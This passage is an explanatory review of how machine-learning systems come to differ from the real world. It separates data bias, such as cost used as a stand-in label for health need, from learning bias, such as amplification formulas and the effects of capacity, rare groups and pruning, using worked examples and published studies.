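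Suppose the true value is 0.20 and the model predicts 0.10. If the records show 0.15, they are 0.05 below the true value, and the model is 0.05 below the records. Half of the squared bias is then the cross term, which comes from the two deviations together. If the records show 0.30 instead, the model's squared deviation from the records is four times the total squared bias. A claim such as "a quarter of the error comes from the data" therefore has no definite meaning without a rule for dividing the cross term.

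Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, derive such a formula for a linear model whose training method penalises steep slopes. Their formula for the error has the usual bias and variance terms, a term that depends only on the gap between the rule behind the training labels and the true rule, and a cross term. This kind of penalty can create a case like generator D. Suppose each extra unit of debt adds 2 to a borrower's expected loss, but the records show 3, and the penalty cuts the slope by a third. With plenty of data, the model learns the correct slope of 2. If someone corrects the records to 2 but keeps the penalty, the model learns a slope of about 1.33.

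The split into g and m also misses one kind of data bias. It compares the recorded and true outcomes of people with the same details, but doesn't account for how many people of each kind are in the data. For example, records might be correct for borrowers of every age but include very few young ones. If the true relation between age and default is a curve and the model can only fit a straight line, the line will fit older borrowers well and young ones poorly. Because g equals m at every age, the formula attributes the whole squared bias to the model, even though a different mix of borrowers would have produced a different line.

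Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, use variance, bias and noise to explain why a model makes larger errors for one group than for another. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

where N is noise, B is bias (squared, for squared error) and V is variance. A difference in bias suggests that the model isn't flexible enough to fit both groups. More examples may reduce a difference in variance, and more details about each person may reduce a difference in noise. This is useful advice, but it rests on the assumption that the training examples come from the target population. Chen and colleagues leave faulty data sources and historical bias in the labels out of scope. Without the assumption, a difference in bias could also come from records that are less accurate for one group. The three differences can cancel too, so two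 groups with equal errors may have them for different reasons.

According to *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), error measures for classification, including yes-or-no decisions, do not divide into bias and variance as cleanly as squared error does. In the decomposition that Chen and colleagues use, variance reduces error wherever the model's usual answer differs from the best possible one, because an unusual training set may then lead to the right answer by accident.

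### What would identify the source

Counting the training data is the most direct way to divide the total deviation. Subtracting the proportion in the data from the proportion in the output gives the learning bias without a real-world figure. *How far can bias go?* (2024) could make this comparison because the first OLMo model and Dolma, its training text of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), are both public. For each of 220 occupations, the paper sampled 100,000 documents and looked for sentences in which the occupation appeared with a gendered word. It then prompted the model about the occupations and compared the gender proportions in the model's answers with those in the sentences.

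A lender can calculate the learning bias by comparing its model's predictions with its own records, but it may not know whether the records are right. Comparing the records with a trusted sample of the population, such as a small random survey with carefully checked outcomes, would reveal the data bias. An outsider without the records could only compare the sample with the predictions, which gives the total of the two biases but not the size of each.

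*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* examines a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Among patients with the same very high risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The program had learned to predict the cost of care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues could trace the disparity to the use of cost as the label because they had the program's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health. From the scores alone, the disparity might have looked like a failure of learning.

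Someone who can retrain a model can do that instead of counting its original data. Suppose they retrain each generator, using its own method, on images in which exactly 20% of the engineers are women. The data bias is then zero, so any remaining gap is learning bias. A's method would probably produce 20% and B's 10%. The result strictly applies only to the new images, because the learning bias may depend on the data. Retraining a large model is also expensive, and outsiders can rarely do it.

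Squared error still has a cross term. With all three figures, the lender can calculate every term in the formula, but it must decide how much of the cross term to attribute to the data.

### The case for measuring the total

The best argument for defining bias by the real world is that the total deviation affects people, whatever its source. A patient whose risk score is too low misses the same care whether the error came from the records or from how the model learned from them. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, and that estimate would be just as important if nobody knew the cause of the disparity.

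Anyone who can use a system can measure its total deviation from the real world, provided they have a good real-world figure to compare it with. Gupta and Brown tested GPT-image-1, an image generator from OpenAI, without seeing its training data. It drew men in 80% of its pictures of programmers, compared with 97% to 100% for the four Stable Diffusion models. The margin of error was about 20 percentage points because they used only 20 pictures per occupation, but they could have narrowed it just by generating more. An auditor would have needed OpenAI's cooperation, however, to measure the learning bias.

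Agreement with the data is also a poor goal in itself. Generator A has no learning bias and is still wrong about engineers. Varoquaux gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers mix simulated driving into the training data because real recordings contain very few accidents. He sees bias as a gap between the available data and the desired behaviour, so in his view no data are unbiased in themselves.

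These are good reasons to measure the total deviation from the real world, and a regulator deciding whether a system is fit for use may need nothing more, but a developer deciding what to repair also needs to know the source. Obermeyer and colleagues agree that outside audits can document disparities, but write that without the training data, the objective and the prediction method, "we can only guess" at how they arise.

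## How training data come to differ from the real world

Data bias can occur even when every record is accurate. For example, a lender could have accurate files on past borrowers who are nothing like its future applicants. Historical bias is different because, in that case, the data match the world.

### Who gets into the data

Data can be unrepresentative because people choose whether to take part. Hellström and colleagues give the example of an online survey about computer use, which mainly attracts people interested in technology. Data can also be unrepresentative because part of the population has disappeared. A bank that judges its fund management by its current funds gets a flattering result, because it has already closed or merged many of the funds that did badly.

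*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found a large skew toward English in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In a sample of 600 conversations, 76.3% were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Only one conversation was in Arabic, whereas a proportionate sample would have contained about 31, since Arabic speakers make up about 5.2% of internet users.

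A developer can notice that a group is over- or underrepresented by comparing its share of the data with its share of the population. This works only for attributes that somebody recorded or can infer. A survey that reached only people with free time in the afternoon might match the census perfectly on age and sex, so comparing those figures would not reveal that everyone else was missing.

### Outcomes known for only some people

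A lender has a form from everyone who applied for a loan, but it learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted. In this invented example, 1,000 people apply. Loan officers interview them all and reject those who make a bad impression, but don't record the impression. Nobody can observe whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, because they never had a loan.

| Income | Applied | Granted | Defaulted | Refused | Would have defaulted | Recorded default rate | True default rate |
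|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 600 | 500 | 25 | 100 | 20 | 5% | 7.5% |
| Irregular | 400 | 100 | 10 | 300 | 90 | 10% | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 35 | 400 | 110 | 5.8% | 14.5% |

A model that learns default rates from these records will estimate a 10% risk for people with irregular incomes, when their actual risk is 25%. The estimate is too low because the officers accepted only a quarter of these applicants and were good at picking the more reliable ones. If the officers had decided using only details that the model also receives, plus chance, accepted and refused applicants with the same details would default equally often, and the recorded rates would be about right.

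The lender can easily see that 400 outcomes are missing, but it is much harder to tell how they would change the default rates. From the records alone, the true default rate for irregular earners could be anything from 2.5%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 77.5%, if all of them would have. To narrow this range, the lender could lend to 50 randomly chosen irregular earners whom it would normally refuse. If 15 of them defaulted, it would estimate 90 defaults among all 300 refused irregular earners. Adding the known defaults gives the correct overall rate of 25%. With so few loans, though, the margin of error would run from roughly 15% to 35%.

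Hospitals have test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. According to the literature review *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*, unequal ordering of laboratory tests in intensive care, such as blood lactate tests, can bias AI models.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

The best-known example of a label that stands in for something else comes from a program that chose patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

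Obermeyer and colleagues studied the program as one large academic hospital used it from 2013 to 2015, comparing 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. The program calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims in the previous year, without using race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically for a scheme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The program prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

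The scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. But the scores did not predict health equally well. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons for the lower spending include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices. The data recorded spending accurately and the program learned to predict it well, but spending was a poor measure of need.

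To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each model had to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
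| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The drawback was that the selected patients accounted for less of the hospital's spending. The more widely quoted rise from 17.7% to 46.5% comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real model would have to predict, so 46.5% is a better measure of the size of the disparity than of what a new label would achieve.

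The program's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that the company, Optum, called the study's conclusions misleading, arguing that health systems use much more than cost to select patients. The hospital's enrolment figures suggest that these other criteria made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled there. Of the patients who joined the scheme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have produced 26.9%.

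*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) found that a stand-in label can also make extra information harmful. The researchers used a synthetic version of the hospital's data, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, to train two models to predict cost. One model received 150 details about each patient, including past spending and demographics, and the other received only the 128 that described current health. The model with less information found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the scheme had. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but between two equally ill patients it may mostly indicate who has better access to care.

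A model can also mispredict cost itself. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* examined data on 2.6 million people in Medicaid, the US health insurance scheme for people with low incomes. A standard model underpredicted monthly costs for Black patients and overpredicted them for white patients, with differences of $11 to $46. A more flexible model with more information reduced the differences to between $5 and $25. Better modelling could help here because the predictions differed from the recorded costs, but it would not have fixed the hospital program, whose cost predictions were already accurate for both groups.

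### Measurements that are worse for some groups

A label or an input can describe the right thing and still be less accurate for some people than for others. Pulse oximeters, for example, estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* reports that differences in skin characteristics have led to systematic racial bias in their readings. A hospital could discover this bias by checking the readings against blood samples from the same patients, but a model that receives only the readings cannot correct them.

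Uneven measurement can also distort an audit meant to detect it. Medicare, the US insurance scheme for older people, adjusts its payments to insurers using patients' diagnosed conditions. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* points out that if doctors underdiagnose minority patients, those patients' predicted spending will be too low. The paper's estimates of the disparities rely on the same diagnoses, so they are probably too small.

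### Why a wrong label is invisible from inside the data

Suppose doctors have diagnosed an illness in 10% of the patients in each of two groups, and that they never diagnose it in a healthy person. Then

recorded rate = true rate × share of cases that doctors detect

If a hospital's records show that 10% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, the true rates may still differ. If doctors detect every case in the first group but only half the cases in the second, the true rates are 10% and 20%. But the same records could have come from a hospital where both groups have a true rate of 10% and doctors miss no cases, so no analysis of the records alone can distinguish the two situations. More records would only make the 10% estimate more precise. Patients held back for testing have the same kind of diagnoses, so a model that predicts 10% for everyone would pass, even if the developers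 tested it on each group separately.

Contradictions in the data, such as an appointment recorded after a patient's death, reveal errors. Disagreement between two people who label the same case can reveal carelessness, but not a prejudice they share. A second measure in the same dataset can also raise suspicion that a label is distorted. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used insurance records for 1,024 patients to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels. It reports that its method can identify the least distorted label even from this small sample. However, it had three labels to choose from, and the judgement that chronic conditions reflect need more closely than spending does came from medicine, not from the records.

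Conventional checks can be falsely reassuring. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a standard validity test as a label, because it is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use.

### Data from another time or place

Training data can accurately describe a population other than the one the model is meant for. Suresh and Guttag note that data representative of Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and that data from Boston 30 years ago probably don't represent Boston today. Programs that learn word associations from one decade's text reproduce that decade's stereotypes.

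The usual test set has the same fault as the training data, but a test on recent cases from the place where people will use the system can reveal it. Hellström and colleagues describe a comparison of six common image datasets, in which programs trained to recognise objects in one dataset performed less than half as well, on average, on the others. One possible reason is that a program learns to recognise snowmobiles by the snow around them, and then fails to recognise one in a garage.

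Web collections can also change after they are assembled. LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, contains links to the images rather than the images themselves. When Girrbach and colleagues downloaded it in September 2022, they could recover only 90.7% of the image-caption pairs. If links from some countries or years break more often than others, developers who download the dataset at different times will train on different populations.

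### Outputs that return as training data

A system can influence the data that its developers later use to retrain it. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the police spend 60% of their patrol hours in one of them and make 60% of their arrests there. If a program assigns next year's patrols in proportion to arrests, it will repeat the 60–40 split, and the next set of arrests will appear to confirm the program's choice. If it sends every patrol to the district with more arrests, the patrols will record no arrests in the other district.

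A lender that underestimates the risk of lending to people with irregular incomes will accept more of them and soon see the defaults, but one that overestimates the risk will refuse them and never see the repayments that would prove it wrong. Making some loans or assigning some police patrols at random, instead of by the model's predictions, would reveal both kinds of error.

One model's output can also enter another model's data. Hellström and colleagues call the result "inherited bias", and give the example of a smile detector that works less well at some ages and supplies data to a second program. The same thing could happen to the image generator in the engineer example. Women were 15% of the engineers in its training images and 10% of those it drew. If its pictures spread across the web and make up a third of the engineers in the next collection, women's share of that collection will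 be

⅔ × 15% + ⅓ × 10% ≈ 13.3%

The first model's learning bias has become part of the second model's data bias. If the second model also draws women at two thirds of their share in the data, women will be about 9% of the engineers it draws. A developer could notice the change by comparing the new collection with one from before the generator existed, or by tracking which images are synthetic.

### Comparing a dataset with the population

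*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) measured data bias in image collections that developers commonly use to train models. The researchers took captions that mentioned any of 20 common things, such as houses, cars and beaches. A language model picked out the place names, looked them up in a geographical database and assigned each caption to a country. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, about 91% of the countries it assigned were correct. Another program removed pictures that didn't show the thing mentioned in the caption.

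Across three collections with English captions, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures of 20 things, such as cars and hotels, that had a known location. Africa accounted for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. These figures alone don't measure data bias, because countries differ in how many cars and hotels they have. Basu and colleagues found real-world counts for eight of the 20 things from sources such as the United Nations. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the pictures was less than two thirds of its real share, and overrepresented if it was at least one and a half times its real share. In Re-LAION2B-en, one of the three collections, an average of 33.8% of countries were underrepresented and 32.4% overrepresented.

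Selective recording also affects the measurement itself. About 55% of the captions in that collection gave no clue to the location, with the share ranging from 20% for flags to 83% for kitchens. If Americans are less likely than Kenyans to mention the country in a caption, the true American share is even higher than the measured one, but nobody can check this from the captions.

The size of the gap also depends on what the data are compared with and which unit is counted. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that supplies text for many language models. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of its pages in July 2026. That is about 15 percentage points above English speakers' share of internet users, but 22 points above their share of the world's speakers, which *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs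 in Frontier AI* (2026) puts at 18.5%. Counting websites instead of pages raises the English share to about 49.6%.

For attributes such as sex and race, the measuring tool adds its own error. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) ran two face-analysis programs on the same image collection. One classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and the other more than 70%. Both results show too many men relative to the world population, but the excess is closer to 10 points with the first program and closer to 20 with the second. Girrbach and colleagues checked their labels for race and ethnicity against two people's judgements of 648 images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.64 between the program and the people, and 0.65 between the two people. Perceived race is too subjective for either score to establish that the labels are true.

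Even a census may not be a usable reference. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) lists the official categories of several countries. Brazil's census classifies 45% of the population as *parda*, or mixed, while the US census puts 4% of Americans in its category for people of two or more races who are not Hispanic. An auditor who sorts pictures of Brazilians into American categories can't subtract the Brazilian census figures from the result.

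### When no trusted figure exists

When nobody has reliable figures for the whole population, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true label for a subset of people. Even a subset too small to train a model can show which inputs help predict that label. Another option is to find a second source whose errors have a different cause. They cite research that compared speeding tickets with speeding estimated from mobile phone movements and found that ticketing rates differed between neighbourhoods with similar levels of speeding.

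For most crimes, no such source exists, and arrest records also reflect where the police patrol. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that learns from arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will rate that person as more likely to offend, which is wrong unless living in that area itself makes crime much more likely.

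Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county to examine whether including neighbourhood in a model improves its predictions of crime. They couldn't observe reoffending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions about how it depends on neighbourhood. Leaving neighbourhood out improved the predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record. Including it improved them if people arrested in those areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The choice therefore depends on how the actual reoffending rates of these groups compare, which the simulation can't establish.

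## How a model comes to differ from its training data

A model can depart from its training data even when nothing goes wrong in training. A model that gets as many individual answers right as possible often fails to reproduce the proportions of different answers in the data.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

Suppose a program has to say whether the person in a photograph is a woman or a man. In some of the training photographs, the person stands at a stove with their back to the camera, and 70% of these people are women. If the program always answers "woman" for these photographs, it is right 70% of the time. If it answers "woman" in a random 70% of cases, it is right only 58% of the time, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A program that maximises accuracy therefore labels 100% of these people as women, although only 70% are.

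The program may still have learned the correct proportion. Many models first output a probability, q, that the person is a woman. In training they usually receive a penalty of −log q if the person is a woman and −log(1 − q) if not, so the average penalty for these photographs is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, the share in the data. The cut-off causes the amplification, because a program that answers "woman" whenever q is above 0.5 gives that answer every time. A program that chose "woman" at random with probability q would reproduce the 70% but make more mistakes.

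Clearer evidence reduces the effect. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated how often the best possible predictor, which knows the true probability of each answer, gives the commoner answer too often. If p is the commoner answer's share of the data, the excess is

1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), with β = −log(p / (1 − p)) / D

D is the distance between the average evidence for the two answers, relative to how much the evidence varies, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With p = 0.75 and fairly distinct evidence (D = 2), the predictor gives the more common answer 79% of the time. With weak evidence (D = 0.5), this rises to 99%. If the two answers are equally common, the excess is zero. The formula assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve, but the excess also occurs with real records. In a diabetes dataset,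 the more common answer made up 66% of the records and about 74% of a simple classifier's predictions.

Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, because removing it from the best possible predictor lowers accuracy. The loss of accuracy can be small, though. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined a 2017 model by Zhao and colleagues that labelled people in photographs as women or men. It labelled 75.6% of the images "man", although only 71.2% showed men. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off to make the shares match, Zhao and colleagues' measure of amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Moving a cut-off slightly changes the labels only for borderline photographs, where either label is almost equally likely to be right.

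The size of the excess also depends on how developers train the model. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) trained networks to recognise attributes in photographs of celebrities. For "oval face", a network that learned 40 attributes together gave the rarer of the two answers 84% as often as it occurred, while a network that learned only this attribute from the same photographs gave it 52% as often.

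### The amplification formula

Wang and Russakovsky also proposed a formula for bias amplification that many later experiments use:

BiasAmp = (1 / |A||T|) × Σ [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)]

A is the set of groups, such as women and men, and T is the set of things to predict, such as whether someone is painting. The sum runs over every pair of a group and a thing, and dividing by |A||T|, the number of pairs, turns it into an average. For each pair,

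Δ = P(model predicts painting | group) − P(painting | group)

so Δ is positive if the model predicts painting too often for that group. The value of y is 1 if the group and painting occur together more often than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise. When y is 0, the formula reverses the sign of Δ. Predicting painting even less often for a group that seldom paints therefore counts as amplification too.

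The example below uses Wang and Russakovsky's imaginary dataset of 80 photographs, with invented predictions.

| Group | Photographs | Painting, in the data | Painting, as predicted | Δ | y | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 30 (75%) | 36 (90%) | +0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Men | 40 | 10 (25%) | 8 (20%) | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The amplification is (0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10. On average, the model has moved each group ten percentage points further in the direction the group already leaned.

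The comparison with chance corrects a fault in Zhao and colleagues' measure, which classed an object as male if men were more than half of the people pictured with it. In their photographs, men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens. But the whole collection had about 2.5 times as many men as women, so ovens appeared with women more often than chance would predict. The model exaggerated this link, but the older measure counted the change as a reduction in bias.

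A second version of the formula works in the opposite direction, measuring how often the model calls someone a man given what is really in the picture. This can show which prediction is at fault when a model predicts both gender and objects. Men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the data and 83% in the model's output. The model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men, but it called too many people men when there was a keyboard in the picture, so the fault lay in how it identified gender.

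A score of zero means only that the predictions are as skewed as the data. They can still be unfair if the data reflect historical bias. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in the COMPAS risk scores at nearly every cut-off, but the false positive rates of the two racial groups they compared differed widely at all realistic cut-offs.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that most models that predict a biased outcome, such as rearrest, are likely to be more biased than their training data, because a model that maximises accuracy learns to treat traits that correlate with being Black as signs of high risk. A model can become more biased in this way, but predicting a biased outcome doesn't by itself mean that it will. It can also reproduce a correlation without strengthening it, as the COMPAS scores did by Wang and Russakovsky's measure.

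The formula can miss a skew that the model creates. Suppose half of the women and half of the men in the data are painting, but the model predicts painting for 70% of the women and 30% of the men. Neither group is more likely to be painting in the data, so y is 0 for both, and the contributions of −0.2 and +0.2 cancel. *DPA* (2024) notes that several measures fail on balanced data and proposes one based on how well one can guess a person's group from the predictions, and the predictions from the group.

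### Experiments with a controlled skew

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) carried out the first systematic experiments on when amplification occurs. To get groups unrelated to what the pictures showed, they inverted some images, like photographic negatives, and treated inverted and normal images as two groups. They randomly split the kinds of objects in standard image collections into a positive and a negative class, and trained networks to tell the classes apart.

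Hall and colleagues controlled the skew with a number, ε, inverting a share ½ − ε of the positive images and ½ + ε of the negative ones. With ε = 0.3, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, which made inversion a useful but unreliable clue to the class. They ran most experiments 20 times because models trained in the same way can differ in how much they amplify bias.

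On Fashion MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing, the networks showed no amplification when ε was zero or at its maximum of ½, where inversion reveals the class perfectly and the skew cannot grow. At values in between, they consistently amplified the skew, usually by more when the skew was larger. The result at ε = 0 is weak evidence, because with two classes and exactly balanced groups the terms of the formula cancel whatever the model predicts.

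On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of objects, the networks dampened the bias when the skew was total. Hall and colleagues suggest that this happened because the networks couldn't always detect whether a photograph was inverted. A network trained only to detect inversion correctly classified 96% of the CIFAR-100 images and 100% of the Fashion MNIST images.

Hall and colleagues next varied the networks' capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern they can fit. They changed the number of layers, their width, and the weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights. In each case, amplification was lowest at a moderate capacity and rose on either side in a V shape. They suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, while a large network can learn both what is in the picture and whether it is inverted, and uses the inversion to become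 more confident.

A weight decay of 0.00019 gave the best accuracy, while 0.00052 gave the least amplification. A developer who tuned the network only for accuracy would get more amplification than necessary. But finding the setting that minimizes amplification requires knowing each image's group, and developers of real systems often lack that information or prefer not to collect it.

Amplification also changed during training. With ε = 0.3, the networks quickly became accurate on images whose class was the usual one for their group, but improved much more slowly on the others. Amplification was therefore strongest early on, then fell, and rose slightly towards the end. Hall and colleagues suspected that the networks used inversion first because it was easier to recognise than the objects. To test this, they swapped the tasks, so that the networks predicted inversion and the object determined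 the group. This time, the networks dampened the skew early in training.

Hall and colleagues also blended pairs of photographs, one of which determined the class and the other the group. The networks dampened the skew when the class photograph was easier to see and amplified it when the group photograph was much easier to see. Together with the swap, this is good evidence that networks amplify a skew by using an easy cue in place of a hard one.

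Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Networks trained on very few images also amplified less, probably because they hadn't learned the skew at all. These results come from image recognition with two classes and two artificial groups. Real groups are usually harder to recognise than inverted photographs, and more closely related to the task.

Easy cues may also mislead the preference models that score a language model's answers during post-training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that some superficial features appeared at different rates in the preferred and rejected answers of a common training set, which could teach preference models to rely too much on those features.

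### Rare groups, penalties and weak cues

Training can overlook a small group for a long time. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its total error. If L₁ is the majority's part of that error and L₀ is the minority's, the total is

L = L₁ + L₀

When the minority is small, L₀ barely affects the total, so almost every adjustment that reduces L suits the majority. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, a model fitted only to the majority has nearly the same weights as one fitted to everyone. In one of their experiments, moving from the majority-only model to the one fitted to everyone changed the weights by only 0.6% but took 469 epochs, or passes through the training data.

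Bachoc and colleagues also measured how much longer a network took to reach 90% accuracy on a rare group than on the data as a whole. They used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images of each of ten kinds of object, and kept only 1% of the images of one kind. A small network needed 450% more training to reach 90% accuracy on the rare kind, and the largest needed 145% more. When they kept 80% of the images, there was no delay.

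The delay depends on more than how rare the examples are. In US census records where high-income women made up 3% of the examples, the network needed 416% more training. In a collection of satellite images where bluish pictures also made up about 3%, the network needed only 45% more.

A developer who watches only overall accuracy may stop training too early. If 3% of the examples belong to a rare group, a model can fail on all of them and still be 97% accurate.

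Errors of this kind also change proportions. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) examines programs that score the work of pupils who are learning English and of other pupils. In each group, the share of pupils who get a high score from the model is the share in the data, plus the high scores it gives by mistake, minus those it misses. The gap between the groups therefore grows by

(FP_other − FP_learners) + (FN_learners − FN_other)

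where FP is the share of a group that wrongly gets a high score and FN is the share that wrongly doesn't. Suppose 50% of the other pupils and 30% of the learners have high scores in the data. The model wrongly gives high scores to 6% of the other pupils and 2% of the learners, and misses 4% and 8%. It then gives high scores to 52% of the other pupils and 24% of the learners, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 28. The paper expects this pattern when learners are underrepresented in the training data.

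Regularisation, which uses penalties such as weight decay to stop a model from memorising its examples, can also cost small groups most. Suppose a lender's model predicts the average default rate for everyone, plus a correction c for each group. The training method adds a penalty of λc² to the total squared error. If a group has n borrowers and its recorded default rate is d points from the average, the method chooses

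c = d × n / (n + λ)

With λ = 50, a group of 950 borrowers gets 95% of the correction it needs, but a group of 50 gets only half. If d is 10 points, the prediction for the large group is half a point away from its records, and the prediction for the small group is five points away. The penalty in this example pulls the groups' predictions towards the average, so it reduces the differences between them.

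A model can also favour one answer when both are equally common. Leino and colleagues generated data with one strong cue for each answer and many weak cues that all pointed to the same answer. With little data, gradient descent gave the weak cues too much weight, and their combined effect made the model predict that answer too often. The excess shrank with more data.

The best possible predictor would not make this mistake, so correcting it does not have to reduce accuracy. Leino and colleagues removed weak features from a network that predicted which celebrities had the label "attractive", and this eliminated 95% of the excess.

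### One shared model or two separate ones

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, define amplification by errors instead of shares. They compare a model trained on two groups together with separate models trained on each group. If R₁ and R₂ are the expected errors for the two groups, then

amplification = |R₂(shared) − R₁(shared)| / |R₂(separate) − R₁(separate)|

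For example, if the separate models have errors of 10 and 12 and the shared model has errors of 9 and 15, the amplification is 6 / 2 = 3. A value below 1 means that sharing a model narrowed the gap.

Subramonian and colleagues derived formulas for these errors in a simplified, linear neural network. The formulas predict that amplification can occur even when the groups are equally large and no misleading cue connects group and outcome. This can happen, for example, when a person's details relate to the outcome differently in each group, because a shared model has to use one rule for both.

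Amplification also depends on the size of the model. Subramonian and colleagues found that it was generally above 1 when the model had more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, and that it grew with longer training. With fewer parameters than examples, it was generally below 1. This growth appears to conflict with Hall and colleagues' finding that amplification fell during most of training, but Hall and colleagues measured shares of predictions rather than gaps in error.

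Training one model on several groups can help a group whose records are worse. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. A model trained on both colours did about equally well on each, because it could learn about green digits from the better-labelled red ones.

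The theory assumes roughly bell-shaped data and covers only linear models, so it is better at showing which effects are possible than at predicting their size in a modern network. However, it correctly predicted the direction of the effect in the coloured-digits test, for which Subramonian and colleagues used an ordinary non-linear network.

### Compression and privacy

Developers often compress a trained model so that it needs less memory and computation to run. Pruning, for example, removes some of its weights or layers. In 2020, Hooker and colleagues reported that pruning could leave a model's average accuracy almost unchanged while causing many errors on rare kinds of examples.

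Pruning does not always increase bias. By pruning gradually and training for longer, Iofinova and colleagues removed 90–95% of their networks' weights with no significant increase in bias. When they removed 95–99.5%, bias increased for some attributes. Their unpruned networks also amplified bias, so pruning isn't necessarily the cause when a pruned model amplifies bias.

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, pruned a speech recognition system and tested it on recordings of seven ethnic groups. Removing two of the 32 layers that process sound lowered the overall share of words it got wrong from 21.6% to 21.1%, but raised the share for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. With eight layers removed, the error rate was 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers, and the gap between these groups had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage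 points.

But pruning had roughly doubled both groups' error rates, so the difference between them grew while the rate for Black speakers remained about twice the rate for Asian speakers. In a second collection of recordings, the gaps between accents did not clearly widen.

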